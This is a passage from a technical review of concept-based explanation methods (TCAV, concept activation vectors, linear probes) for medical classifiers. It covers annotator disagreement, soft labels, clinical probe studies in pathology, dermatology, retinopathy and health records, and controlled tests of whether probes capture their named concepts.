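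Mittmann and colleagues trained models on both kinds of label. One training objective was cross-entropy, which for a single pixel is lowest when the model's predicted probabilities equal the soft label. A model gains nothing by being surer than the pathologists were. The other, SoftDiceLoss, adapts the Dice score, a common measure of overlap. For each class it computes

2 × Σ(p × y) / Σ(p + y)

where p is the predicted probability for a pixel, y is the share of pathologists who chose the class, and the sums run over all pixels. The objective averages this over classes and subtracts the result from 1. A rare finding therefore counts as much as a common one.

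To compare the models, Mittmann and colleagues added up the probabilities of all explanations that belong to the same Gleason pattern. Models trained on explanations with SoftDiceLoss had a Dice score of 0.713 for the patterns, compared with 0.691 for models trained directly on the patterns. Each figure averages only three training runs, but training on explanations did not reduce accuracy.

Soft labels made a much larger difference when the training objective was held fixed. With cross-entropy, models trained on explanations had a class-averaged Dice score of 0.625 for the patterns when they learned from soft labels and 0.168 with majority votes. When models learned the patterns directly, the two kinds of label performed about equally well. Pathologists agreed much more about patterns than about explanations, so majority voting discarded less information.

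The method failed on the rarest explanations. For single cells, glomeruloid glands, compressed glands and comedonecrosis (dead tissue inside a gland), 88% to 95% of the marked pixels were marked by only one pathologist. The model assigned some probability to comedonecrosis but almost never ranked it first, even though the finding matters for a patient's risk. A soft label of ⅓ does not show whether one pathologist was mistaken or the other two overlooked something.

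*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) describes a model with one output for the concept and a separate output that learns to predict whether annotators will disagree about it. The second output could warn a clinician that a finding is disputed, but it depends on annotators actually disagreeing.

### Remedies when annotators share a blind spot

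These methods help with random error because the correct answer is still in the labels, either as the most common answer for similar images or as a minority opinion. They cannot restore a finding that annotators consistently miss. Suppose again that annotators report erythema in 90% of cases on light skin and 50% on dark skin, and that a flexible model can recognise both redness and skin tone. The table shows what this model would learn to predict for skin that really has erythema.

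| Training method | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training on one annotator's labels | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| CPO on one annotator's labels | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Majority vote of five annotators with independent errors | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Soft labels from five annotators | 0.90 | 0.50 |

No method closes the gap between light and dark skin, and voting widens it. CPO narrows it only by making the model less confident on light skin. Sharpness-aware training adds no information about the missed cases either. Soft labels have one advantage if the annotators err independently, because most dark-skin cases then have at least one vote for erythema that a reviewer could follow up. If all five annotators miss the same faint cases, the soft label is zero and the reviewer has no vote to follow up.

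Asking an expert to correct uncertain concepts is also unlikely to solve the problem. Among images with a predicted probability of erythema below 0.5, ranking by uncertainty is the same as ranking by that probability. Confident learning uses this ranking for images labelled "absent", and it did worse than the disease-only baseline. An expert judging the same photograph may also miss the redness.

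Testing a model against labels with the same omissions as its training labels compounds the problem, because it favours models that copy those omissions. In a hypothetical test of 100 images of dark skin, 40 show erythema, but annotators report only the 20 most visible cases. One model detects all 40 cases, and another detects only the 20 reported. The second model scores higher because the first model's 20 additional correct detections are counted as false positives.

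| | Detects all 40 cases | Copies the omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real cases found | 100% | 50% |
| Agreement with the annotators' labels | 80% | 100% |
| Kappa with the annotators' labels | 0.55 | 1.00 |

The worse model gets a perfect score, and the better one appears to produce 20 false positives. Developers who select the model that agrees best with such labels would get the one that misses half of the erythema.

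Li and colleagues recommend comparing labels across skin tones within each disease. This comparison can suggest that some labels are wrong, but identifying the mislabelled images requires information the original annotators lacked, such as an in-person examination or a validated measurement of redness. For new datasets, Li and colleagues also recommend that annotation guidelines describe how erythema looks on dark skin, so that annotators look for violet or dusky areas as well as red ones.

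## Clinical studies that compare probes with clinicians' concepts

Researchers who probe a clinical classifier can seldom detect omissions that all their raters share. They usually compute a score for each concept and check whether it fits what clinicians know about the disease. A good fit makes the explanation plausible, but how much it reveals about the classifier depends on the labels, the probe, and how easily the same fit could arise for another reason.

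### Diabetic retinopathy

In the original TCAV paper, Kim and colleagues examined a neural network that grades diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease, from photographs of the back of the eye. The grades run from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most advanced form). Doctors choose a grade by looking for findings such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels) and scars from laser treatment. The researchers computed a TCAV score for each finding and discussed the results with one doctor. They do not say who labelled the findings or how often the labellers agreed.

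At level 4, the scores matched medical knowledge, since they were high for findings that doctors use to diagnose that level and low for one they do not use. At level 1, microaneurysms scored high, as expected, but so did a category of aneurysms (HMA) that is more typical of level 2. The classifier also often graded level 1 eyes as level 2. The doctor said she would like to tell the model to give HMA less weight at level 1.

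Kim and colleagues describe the grading error as consistent with the unexpected score, but the connection is weak. A high score at level 1 means that a small step towards HMA usually raises the level 1 output. That alone should make the classifier choose level 1 more often, but its error was to choose level 2. The two observations are consistent only if the same step raises the level 2 output even more. For example, if a step raised the level 1 output by 0.1 and the level 2 output by 0.3, the image would count towards a high level 1 score even though the prediction moved towards level 2.

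### Skin lesions

Lucieri and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for their melanoma network, using concept labels from Derm7pt and PH². They checked whether each TCAV score matched how dermatologists use the finding, and concluded that the network used the concepts correctly.

Derm7pt has a single label for each finding, so it cannot be used to measure agreement between annotators. In the study by Rodríguez-Lomba and colleagues, the five observers agreed only moderately on the same findings. Label error could account for part of the probes' low accuracy. Probes trained on a different annotator's labels might have learned different directions, and the published scores do not show whether the conclusion would still hold.

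### Breast cancer biomarkers

*Determining breast cancer biomarker status and associated morphological features using deep learning* (Gamble, Jaroensri et al., 2021) applied TCAV to tissue slides. Breast cancer treatment depends partly on whether the tumour has oestrogen receptors (ER), progesterone receptors (PR) and the protein HER2. Laboratories normally test for each with a special stain. The researchers trained a network for each biomarker to predict it from slides with an ordinary stain. On small patches of tissue, the networks had an AUC of 0.94 for ER and PR and 0.81 for HER2.

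After discussions with breast pathologists, the researchers chose six concepts with known or likely links to the biomarkers:

- low-grade carcinoma
- high-grade carcinoma
- invasive lobular carcinoma
- ductal carcinoma in situ, which has not spread beyond the milk ducts
- fibrous changes in the tissue next to the tumour
- immune cells inside the tumour

The study sampled at least 100 patches per concept from regions that pathologists had marked on 45 slides, and trained 20 probes to distinguish these patches from random ones. Sixteen pathologists labelled the biomarkers, but the main article does not give the number who marked each concept region or their level of agreement.

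The scores largely matched what pathologists knew. In the ER network, low-grade carcinoma was associated with positive predictions and immune cells with negative ones. High-grade carcinoma was more strongly associated with PR-negative predictions than with PR-positive ones. For HER2, low-grade and lobular carcinoma were more strongly associated with negative predictions.

Single scores are hard to interpret because the random patches came from all tissue areas, while several of the concepts are types of tumour. A CAV for "low-grade carcinoma" might therefore partly separate tumour from everything else. That distinction is relevant to the networks' task, because one of their three outputs is for tissue without invasive cancer. Contrasts between low-grade and high-grade carcinoma are better evidence, since both sets of concept patches show tumour, but they could still reflect a related feature,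 such as how densely the cells are packed.

The choice of concepts also made a match likely. The researchers picked findings that tend to occur with a given biomarker status, so a network that relied on some other correlate of that status could have produced similar scores.

Gamble and colleagues ran a second analysis without choosing concepts in advance. They sorted patches into 25 groups by visual similarity, and five pathologists described the groups without seeing the networks' predictions. The analysis showed that the networks classified most patches from mucinous tumours, which contain pools of mucus, as negative for ER and PR, although other studies find that most such tumours are positive. The six concepts could not have revealed this mismatch. The researchers suggest that the training data contained too few mucinous tumours or that the special stains give variable results in this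 tissue. They also warn that people tend to see and describe the features they already know.

### Health records

*Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records* (Mincu, Baur and colleagues, 2020) defines concepts by rules instead of asking raters to label them. The network it studies processes hospital records hour by hour and predicts whether a patient will develop acute kidney injury within 48 hours, with an AUC of 0.80. One clinician assessed the concepts and the results.

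| Concept | Patients with the concept | Comparison patients | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury | Normal kidney function, then moderate injury | No kidney injury | Accurate probe; clear positive effect on the output |
| NSAIDs (a class of painkillers that can harm the kidneys) | Received an NSAID, then had kidney injury | Had kidney injury without an NSAID | Less accurate probe; small and unclear effect |
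| Antibiotics | Received an antimicrobial drug, then had kidney injury | Had kidney injury without such a drug | Probe AUC of 0.69 to 0.73, depending on the layer; some effect |
| Sex | Women who had kidney injury | Men who had kidney injury | No probe did significantly better than chance |

The kidney-injury concept is deliberately circular. It nearly repeats what the network predicts, so the researchers used it to check that the method could detect an obvious effect. They also simulated records in which they chose which concept drove which outcome. As expected, the scores in these records stayed close to zero for the concept that had no effect.

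Applying a fixed rule to each record removes disagreement between raters, but the resulting label may not measure the concept it is named after. Mincu and colleagues used antibiotics as a sign of bacterial infection, which in turn stood for sepsis, a known risk factor for kidney injury. But doctors also give antibiotics to prevent infection, and some antibiotics can damage the kidneys. The probe could have detected infection, preventive treatment or drug toxicity, and any of these could explain a positive score.

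Weak results were just as ambiguous. According to Mincu and colleagues, the small NSAID effect could mean that the CAV missed the right direction or that the network barely used it. They also say that the failed probes for sex do not rule out that the network relied on sex, because the patients may have been too varied or the chosen time window may have missed the relevant differences.

### Concepts measured on cell nuclei

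A measurement can replace the yes/no label altogether. Graziani, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2020), in *Concept attribution*, fit a probe to a number, such as the area of the cell nuclei in an image:

c(x) = v · Φ(x) + error

Here c(x) is the measurement for image x, Φ(x) is the list of activations in one layer, and v is the list of weights that best predicts the measurement. The regression concept vector is v scaled to length 1, and it points in the direction in which the predicted measurement rises fastest. R² measures the probe's quality as the share of the variation in the measurement that the probe predicts.

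The researchers applied the method to a network that detects breast cancer in tissue patches with 92% accuracy. They took measurements from 300 other patches with nuclei outlined by hand. Pathologists judge similar properties by eye when they grade how abnormal nuclei look. The table gives R² for the deepest layer tested, using each channel's highest activation, and two scores for the effect on the tumour output. One of these, the bidirectional score, multiplies R² by the average directional derivative, divides by the derivative's standard deviation, and rescales the results so that the largest has an absolute value of 1.

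| Measurement | What it describes | R² | TCAV score | Bidirectional score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Size of the nuclei | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Contrast | Differences in brightness between nearby pixels | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Angular second moment | Uniformity of the texture | 0.70 | 0.05 | −0.53 |
| Correlation | How well one pixel predicts its neighbour | 0.64 | 0.01 | −1 |

The texture results fit pathologists' expectations, since tumour nuclei often look irregular and the tumour output tended to rise with contrast and fall with uniformity. The result for area is less clear. Tumour nuclei also tend to be large, yet a step towards larger nuclei raised the output in only 34% of images. The positive bidirectional score implies that the average effect was slightly positive, which can happen if the output rose strongly in a minority of images and fell weakly in the rest. The two scores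 therefore support different conclusions about whether the network associates larger nuclei with tumour, as pathologists do.

Graziani and colleagues dropped two other measurements, including how elongated the nuclei are, because the probes predicted them poorly. As with the probes for sex, poor predictions do not show that the network ignores the shape of nuclei.

Two pathologists might disagree about when a nucleus counts as "enlarged", and measuring its area avoids that question. People still have to outline the nuclei, though, and area is only part of what pathologists mean by abnormal nuclei. The regression's fit is also hard to judge with few images. At the network's first layer, which has 64 channels, R² for area was 0.34, but it fell to 0.16 after a correction for the number of activations in the regression. The correction does not work at most deeper layers, because they have more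 activations than there are images (300).

The same researchers studied a network that grades an eye disease in premature babies. Probes predicted the width and curvature of retinal vessels with an R² of up to 0.80. The network's only input was an outline of the vessels, so one would expect its activations to reflect their shape.

### Agreement within the range of raters

None of these studies gives a figure for how well raters agreed on its concept labels. Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Class visualizations and activation atlases for computational pathology*, used agreement between raters as the standard of comparison. They studied a network that sorts patches of bowel tissue into nine types, such as fat, muscle and tumour, with 92% accuracy. They built an activation atlas, a grid of synthetic images, to see what one of the network's layers encodes.

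1. Run real patches through the network and record the layer's activations.
2. Arrange the activations on a flat map, with similar ones close together, and divide the map into a 10 × 10 grid.
3. Average the activations in each cell of the grid.
4. Start from a random image and adjust it until its activations match the cell's average.

Four pathologists independently assigned each synthetic image to one of the nine tissue types or marked it as uncertain. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.58. The researchers then labelled the cells automatically by several methods. One of them, attribution, uses gradients to estimate how much a cell's activations contribute to each tissue type's output. Its labels agreed with the pathologists' about as well as the pathologists agreed with each other. Labels based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from those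 typical of a tissue type, agreed with the pathologists' at close to chance level.

Agreement within the range found among the raters is a reasonable target when no correct answer exists, since a method cannot match all four pathologists when they disagree. Such agreement suggests that the method could replace one of the pathologists without making the labels less consistent. Measuring agreement also showed that the Mahalanobis labels were useless for this purpose.

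However, the target gets easier to reach as the raters become less accurate. Suppose a finding is present in half of all images, and each rater labels a share p of images correctly, with independent errors and equally common false positives and false negatives. The kappa between two raters is then (2p − 1)². A method that labels a share q of images correctly has a kappa of (2p − 1)(2q − 1) with each rater.

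| Raters' accuracy | Kappa between raters | Kappa of an equally accurate method with a rater | Kappa of a perfect method with a rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| 70% | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.40 |

With the weaker raters, a method that is wrong on 30% of images meets the standard. As with AUC, a result inside the range suggests that the method is no more accurate than a single rater, because a perfect method would score higher.

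One unusual rater can also widen the range so much that almost any method falls within it. In the carcinoma study by Silva-Clavería and colleagues, kappas between pairs of dermatologists ran from 0.07 to 0.75 for the pigment network. A method with a kappa of 0.10 with every dermatologist would have been within that range. Adding raters can widen the range but never narrow it. The criterion also doesn't detect mistakes that all raters share, because a method that makes the same mistakes agrees with all of them.

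Above all, agreement with pathologists does not show what the network relies on. Suppose an atlas cell contains mostly activations from patches of lymphocytes, a type of immune cell. The synthetic image will probably look like lymphocytes to a pathologist because its activations match those of the patches. An accurate network will also favour the "lymphocytes" output there, so the two labels would match whether the network relies on the shape of the cells or the colour of the stain. Gustav and colleagues state that they tested agreement with raters, not causal faithfulness.

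The nine labels are also the network's own output classes rather than findings that support a diagnosis, and most are easy to tell apart. When the researchers studied cancers from different organs, the pathologists agreed less with each other and with the automatic labels as the categories became finer.

### Instruments in gastrointestinal images

A study of gastrointestinal images shows that a result can satisfy clinicians and still be misleading. In *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, Storås, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) trained a network to separate normal images from abnormal ones, with 95% accuracy on test images from the same source. They probed it for two concepts, polyps and instruments. For each concept, they assembled 20 pairs of example sets with 45 images per set and inspected the images by hand. They report no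 measure of agreement between raters, though raters are less likely to disagree about clear pictures of a polyp or a metal tool than about a pigment network.

The TCAV score for polyps was 1 for abnormal images and 0 for normal ones. Instruments had no significant effect. The researchers found this medically unsurprising, because instruments appear in both kinds of image and are not a sign of disease.

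They also used concept relevance propagation (CRP), which works backwards from a prediction to calculate how much each channel of a layer contributed to it. They looked for channels that represented instruments by starting with those with the largest weights in the instrument CAV. In normal images, these channels contributed to the "normal" output, which suggested that the network treated instruments as a sign of health.

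To find out which method was right, the researchers cut insertion tubes out of some images and pasted them into images without instruments. Accuracy fell from 94.3% to 78.3% on abnormal images and rose from 94.9% to 96.7% on normal ones. Both changes would be expected if a tube made the network more likely to classify an image as normal.

This is stronger evidence of reliance than a TCAV score because the researchers changed the image and observed the output. It isn't conclusive, since a pasted tube may cover a polyp or leave an unnatural edge. Pasting in a patch of ordinary bowel lining of the same size and shape would show how much of the drop comes from these side effects.

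Storås and colleagues suggest that TCAV missed the effect because a linear probe can estimate a concept's direction badly. Differences between instruments may also have contributed. The network associated instruments marked with the number 20 with the abnormal class, and the most relevant channels for bright white instruments did not represent instruments. A single direction for "instrument" would mix these effects, and opposite effects could cancel out. A weakness of CRP is that it assumes each concept has its own channel. The article is also inconsistent about whether the methods disagree on the normal or the abnormal class.

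Five gastroenterologists reviewed the explanations. Three had a positive impression of the TCAV scores, which seemed to fit expectations, and two had a positive impression of the CRP heatmaps. If the researchers had relied on these opinions, they would have favoured TCAV, which missed the network's dependence on instruments.

### Reader studies of trust and accuracy

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2024) tested whether explanations help doctors. They asked 76 dermatologists each to diagnose 16 dermoscopic images as melanoma or naevus. In the first phase, the dermatologists saw the images with only the classifier's diagnosis. In the second, they saw the same images with an explanation that named a finding, such as lines radiating from the lesion's edge, and marked where it appeared.

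The dermatologists' balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013). Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Part of the gain may come from seeing the images a second time, because the explanations always came in the second phase. A group that viewed the images twice without explanations would have shown how large that effect was.

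Even if the explanations caused the whole gain, that would not show that the classifier relied on the findings they named. If another classifier made the same predictions from the lesion's diameter but displayed the same text and regions, the dermatologists would see the same screen, so no measurement of them, including their accuracy and trust, could distinguish the two classifiers.

An explanation can help a dermatologist even if it does not reflect how the classifier reached its diagnosis. For example, a note about radial lines may draw attention to a finding the dermatologist had overlooked. Chanda and colleagues trained their system on explanations that dermatologists had annotated, so its explanations may work much like advice from a colleague. They also added a separate output layer for the diagnosis and trained it on images with and without annotations. This improved performance on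 new images, but it is unclear how much the diagnosis depends on the findings shown on the screen.

Earlier studies found that explanations increased dermatologists' confidence in their diagnoses and their trust in the system. Chanda and colleagues point out that these studies relied mainly on self-reports. Their own study used eye tracking as a more objective measure and found that dermatologists' eyes stopped at more points when they disagreed with the classifier. Eye tracking measures the dermatologists' effort and attention, and again the results would be the same for any classifier that showed them the same screen.

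### Four explanations of a mismatch

When a probe's result contradicts a clinician's expectation, the classifier, the probe, the concept labels or the expectation itself may be wrong. Any of these could explain the unexpected score for HMA at level 1 of diabetic retinopathy.

| What may be wrong | How it could explain the high score | What would help to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier | It wrongly treats HMA as a sign of level 1 | Add or remove HMA in an image and observe the outputs |
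| The probe | Its direction also follows microaneurysms, which do indicate level 1 | Test the probe on images that show only one of the two findings |
| The concept labels | Labellers put some microaneurysms in the wrong category | Ask several experts to relabel the images independently |
| The clinician's expectation | HMA occurs at level 1 often enough to be a useful clue | Count the finding in eyes whose grade is well established |

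The doctor assumed that the error was in the classifier. If it was in the probe instead, training the classifier to ignore the probe's direction might have made it worse at recognising microaneurysms. The expectation is also open to question, because Kim and colleagues show only a tendency for HMA to be more frequent at level 2 than at level 1.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the mismatch cannot identify which fault is present. Suppose that each of the four faults has a 10% probability before the test, that at most one is present, and that each would produce a mismatch 80% of the time. With no fault, a mismatch occurs 5% of the time. A mismatch then raises the probability of each fault from 10% to about 23%. A fault is probably present, but all four remain equally likely. Only evidence that is more likely under one fault than under the others can distinguish them.

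The other mismatches also have more than one possible explanation. Mincu and colleagues say the weak NSAID result may come from the probe or the classifier, but it may also come from the labels, which record that a patient received the drug before the injury, not that the drug caused it. Gamble and colleagues suggest that the mismatch for mucinous tumours may come from too few training examples, which would make the classifier wrong, or from variable staining, which would make the biomarker labels wrong.

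A probe's result can also match doctors' expectations because two faults cancel out. In the gastrointestinal study, the classifier probably relied on instruments when it should not have, and the TCAV probe failed to detect this, so the result was the one doctors expected. Researchers who investigate only surprising results would never find such a case. Expected results therefore need the same checks as surprising ones, such as the controls run on classifiers for atrial fibrillation and melanoma.

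## Controlled tests of whether a probe captures its named concept

A probe can predict a concept's labels well by detecting another feature that often occurs with the concept. For example, a probe for an atypical pigment network might respond to large lesions. Researchers have devised several tests for this, mostly using photographs of everyday objects or computer-generated shapes. People rarely disagree about whether a photograph shows a horse, so label error is an unlikely explanation when a probe fails such a test. Clinical labels are less reliable, which affects some tests much more than others.

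### Probes trained without the concept

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained probes for a concept on images that did not contain it. They studied a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories and probed it for 148 kinds of object, such as horses, cars and buildings. The procedure for each kind of object had four steps.

1. Train an ordinary probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without.
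2. Run this probe on further images without the object, and collect 50 that it wrongly classifies as showing it.
3. Train a second probe to separate these false positives from ordinary images without the object.
4. Test both probes on the same 200 new images, half of which show the object.

The ordinary probes had an average accuracy of 81%. The second probes were trained on images that did not show the object, yet they reached 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe for "horse" could do this by detecting pastures, which appear in most photographs of horses.

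The two probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). For comparison, the directions for "sink" and "toilet" had a similarity of 0.44. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that ordinary probes rely heavily on features that predict the object but are not part of it.

The similarity is weaker evidence for this than the accuracy is. Because the first probe selected the second probe's positive examples, the two would be similar even if the first had tracked the object itself. Some false positives may also share real features with the object, as a cow shares legs and a coat with a horse. But the 74% accuracy shows that a probe can be fairly accurate without any examples of its concept, so accuracy alone cannot show that a probe has found the concept.

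This test needs reliable labels, especially for images without the concept. In the earlier example of a rater with a sensitivity of 0.7, 60 of the 780 images labelled "absent" actually had an atypical network. If the first probe flagged 80% of these and 20% of the other 720, 48 of its 192 apparent false positives would actually show an atypical network. The second probe would learn the concept from those 48 images, and its success would look like evidence of a spurious correlation.

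### Measures of alignment

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues use the term concept alignment for how well a probe's direction captures the intended concept. They propose three kinds of measure.

Hard accuracy is a probe's accuracy after the researchers replace the background of each test image with a random one. A probe that recognises horses by the pasture behind them should score poorly.

The segmentation score measures how much of the evidence for the concept comes from the object itself. A convolutional layer's activations form a grid of positions, and each position p contributes

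φ(p) = b/P + Σ v(c, p) × z(c, p)

to the probe's output. Here z is an activation, v is its weight, the sum runs over the layer's channels c, b is the probe's constant term and P is the number of positions. The score is the share of all positive contributions that falls inside the object's outline. If two positions on a horse contribute 2 and 1, and two on the grass contribute 3 and −1, the score is 3/6, or 0.5.

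Augmentation robustness measures how much the probe's output changes when an edit leaves the concept intact, such as mirroring the image. If the edit changes the activations by Δz, robustness is

R = 1 − average of |v · Δz| / ‖Δz‖

where v is the CAV, scaled to length 1. R is 1 if the change is perpendicular to the CAV and 0 if it lies entirely along it.

The researchers compared five probe designs. The classifier probe is a logistic regression, and the pattern probe is the difference of mean activations. The segmentation probe is trained so that its contributions φ match the object's outline. The mixed probe averages the classifier and segmentation directions, while the joint probe is trained on both objectives at once. Each design has a standard version, with a separate weight for every activation, and a translation-invariant version, with one weight per channel shared across all positions.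 The table gives the standard version first.

| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Robustness to a new background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.829 / 0.848 | 0.551 / 0.571 | 0.161 / 0.186 | 0.938 / 0.957 |
| Pattern | 0.804 / 0.823 | 0.535 / 0.539 | 0.143 / 0.155 | 0.908 / 0.913 |
| Segmentation | 0.633 / 0.728 | 0.590 / 0.607 | 0.231 / 0.225 | 0.990 / 0.993 |
| Mixed | 0.831 / 0.848 | 0.571 / 0.586 | 0.193 / 0.205 | 0.957 / 0.968 |
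| Joint | 0.815 / 0.821 | 0.544 / 0.547 | 0.147 / 0.152 | 0.961 / 0.956 |

Translation invariance raised hard accuracy for every design, but by no more than 0.02. Training on outlines had a larger effect. The segmentation probe had the best hard accuracy but lower ordinary accuracy, and the mixed probe was a good compromise between the two. The joint probe had lower hard accuracy than the plain classifier, so adding outlines does not always help. Larger training sets improved the classifier and segmentation probes, but the pattern probe gained little because a few counterexamples barely change an average.

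Even the best hard accuracy, 0.607, is not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Some of the drop may occur because images with pasted backgrounds look unnatural. The segmentation score favours probes trained on outlines because it tests them on the same kind of information. The high robustness values do not show that the probes detect anything, because a random direction in a layer with 100,000 activations would score about 0.997.

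A poorly aligned direction can still be meaningful. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues computed TCAV scores for "dog", a small step along the CAV raised the outputs for dog breeds about 70% of the time, whichever probe they used, compared with close to 50% for most other categories.

Hard accuracy and the segmentation score need outlines as well as labels, and clinicians may disagree about outlines even more than about labels. The EASY readers seldom all marked the same patches as an atypical network, so both measures would depend on who drew the outline. Replacing the skin around a lesion would leave the lesion's size and colour unchanged, so a probe that followed those features would pass. Measuring robustness requires no labels beyond those used to train the probe, but a clinician has to confirm that each edit preserves the finding. Converting an image to greyscale, for example, leaves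 a pigment network visible but removes the blue from a blue-whitish veil.

### How unrelated variation tilts a linear probe

A linear classifier's weights can point away from a concept's direction even when no other feature is correlated with the concept. Suppose an atypical pigment network raises activation a₁ by 1 and leaves a₂ unchanged, so the concept's true direction is (1, 0). Glare, which is equally common with and without the concept, raises or lowers both activations together. Among images with the concept, and among those without it, each activation has a variance of 0.75 and their covariance is 0.5.

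The second activation carries no information about the network, but it does show how much glare there is. A classifier can therefore predict the concept better by subtracting part of a₂ from a₁, which cancels some of the glare. The best ratio of the weights is

w₂ / w₁ = −Cov(a₁, a₂) / Var(a₂) = −0.5 / 0.75 = −0.67

This is a special case of a result that Pahde and colleagues prove for logistic regression and support vector machines, the two most common ways to fit a CAV. The resulting direction is 34 degrees from the true one.

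| | Classifier weights | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | (0.83, −0.55) | (1, 0) |
| AUC for the concept | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Directional derivative if the output depends only on a₂ and falls as it rises | 0.55 | 0 |

The tilted probe predicts the concept better than the correct direction does. It also gives a TCAV score of 1 for a classifier whose output does not depend on a₁, the only activation that encodes the concept.

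The scale of the activations causes a related error. If a₁'s values were multiplied by ten, the concept's effect on a₁ would also be ten times larger, but logistic regression's weight on a₁ would shrink to a tenth, leaving the predictions unchanged. The weight vector would then point almost entirely along a₂.

Pattern-based CAVs avoid both errors by reversing the regression. Instead of predicting the label from the activations, they predict each activation from the label t:

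h = Cov(a, t) / Var(t)

For yes/no labels, h is the difference of means. Glare unrelated to the label cancels out of the covariance. An activation on a larger scale gets a proportionally larger entry.

To test this on real networks, Pahde and colleagues needed to know the true direction, so they controlled which images had a feature. They added timestamps to skin-lesion images and brightened some x-rays of children's hands. They also generated cartoon birds in which a single part, such as a yellow beak, defined each class. The true direction for each image is the network's activations with the feature minus its activations without it. In one type of network, pattern-based CAVs were closer to this direction than the direction from a standard linear classifier was, in all 13 convolutional layers and on all three datasets. The classifier was better at predicting which images had the feature.

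The more accurate direction, the pattern-based CAV, was also more useful for correcting a skin-lesion network. The researchers had put timestamps only on melanoma images, and the network had learned to use them. Its accuracy fell from 82% to 28% when every test image had a timestamp. They then retrained the network with a penalty on sensitivity to the CAV. Accuracy on the timestamped images rose to 69% with the pattern-based CAV and to at most 37% with the other CAVs. The advantage nearly disappeared with a vision transformer, where accuracy was 73% with the pattern-based CAV and 72% with the best alternative.

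These results are compatible with the low hard accuracy of pattern probes because the two studies test different problems. Averaging removes variation unrelated to the concept, such as the glare above, but keeps any feature that is more common when the concept is present. If images with atypical networks also had more glare, enough to raise both activations by an average of 0.5, the difference of means would be (1.5, 0.5), which is 18 degrees from the concept's direction. Photographs of horses pose this problem of correlated features because horses often appear in pastures.

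Pahde and colleagues' comparison needs no human labels because they inserted the features themselves. A similar test for an atypical pigment network would need pairs of images that differ only in the network. Pahde and colleagues also simulated label error by wrongly labeling a growing share of images as having a timestamp. The pattern-based CAV stayed close to the true direction, while the classifiers' directions quickly moved away from it. This fits the earlier derivation for class-conditional error, but image-dependent error would also change the direction of a difference of means.

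### Probe images and comparison images

The direction of a CAV also depends on which images the analyst collects. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues tested this in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, using a network that recognises 365 kinds of scene. They fitted CAVs for the same 32 concepts with each of two public image collections, ADE20k and Pascal. The CAVs predicted the concepts well, with a mean AUC of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal. But the two directions for a concept had a mean cosine similarity of only about 0.08, and the similarity for "rock" was slightly negative.

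Other explanation methods were just as sensitive to the image collection. With ADE20k images, a regression on concept labels explained the network's "hockey arena" output using "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard". With Pascal images, it used "plaything" and "road". The collections also differ in how often a concept appears, with dogs in 12% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probing a network with images that resemble its training data.

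Some of the difference between the CAVs may come from sampling error, since even two CAVs trained on different samples from the same collection would not match exactly. Comparing CAVs trained on two halves of one collection would show how large this error is.

A probe's accuracy also depends on the images used as examples without the concept. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained a network to detect melanoma (AUC 0.91) and probed it for 12 clinical concepts, using Derm7pt labels. The probes were 50% to 65% accurate when the comparison images were random, and 60% to 75% accurate when they were images that Derm7pt labels as lacking the concept. Probes for three non-medical features that the researchers labelled themselves (dark corners, dark borders and rulers) were 80% to 90% accurate.

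Random skin images make a poor comparison set partly because many of them show the finding, so using them as negative examples introduces many label errors.

Comparing two image collections requires labels that mean the same thing in both. If different dermatologists labelled two sets of lesions, the CAVs trained on those sets could differ because the images differ or because the dermatologists label differently. The two effects could be separated if the same raters labelled both sets, or if several raters labelled the same set.

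### Concepts that are harder to learn than the diagnosis

An explanation such as "the network recognises a bathroom by its bathtub" can be correct only if the network can recognise bathtubs. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether models can recognise such concepts by comparing how well they predict concepts and classes. They used average precision, adjusted for how common each concept or class is. Average precision is higher when a model ranks images that show the concept or class above images that do not. The median was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scenes. On the CUB bird photographs, it was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species.

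Ramaswamy and colleagues then looked at the five most important concepts in the explanation of each of ten scenes. Every scene had at least one concept that was harder to learn than the scene itself. For bathrooms, all five concepts (toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door) were harder to learn. They argue that explanations should use only concepts that are easy to learn.

The comparison favours the classes because the researchers used a network trained to recognise the scenes, but only a linear model on top of an existing network for the concepts. A network can also combine several weak clues into a confident answer, so it might use clues that it detects poorly. In the carcinoma study by Silva-Clavería and colleagues, for example, the network was less accurate on the criteria than on the diagnosis, but this alone does not show that the diagnosis did not depend on the criteria.

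When raters disagree, a concept's learnability is a poor guide to whether the classifier encodes it, because label errors lower the score of even a perfect detector. A rule that drops low-scoring concepts would remove disputed findings even if the classifier encoded them perfectly.

### Entangled concepts

Two concepts are entangled if the CAV for one also responds to the other. Nicolson and colleagues studied this with Elements, a set of computer-generated images of coloured and textured shapes in which they controlled how concepts occur together. They trained the same type of network on each of three versions. In the first, colour and shape were independent. In the second, only triangles could be red. In the third, all triangles were red and no other shapes were.

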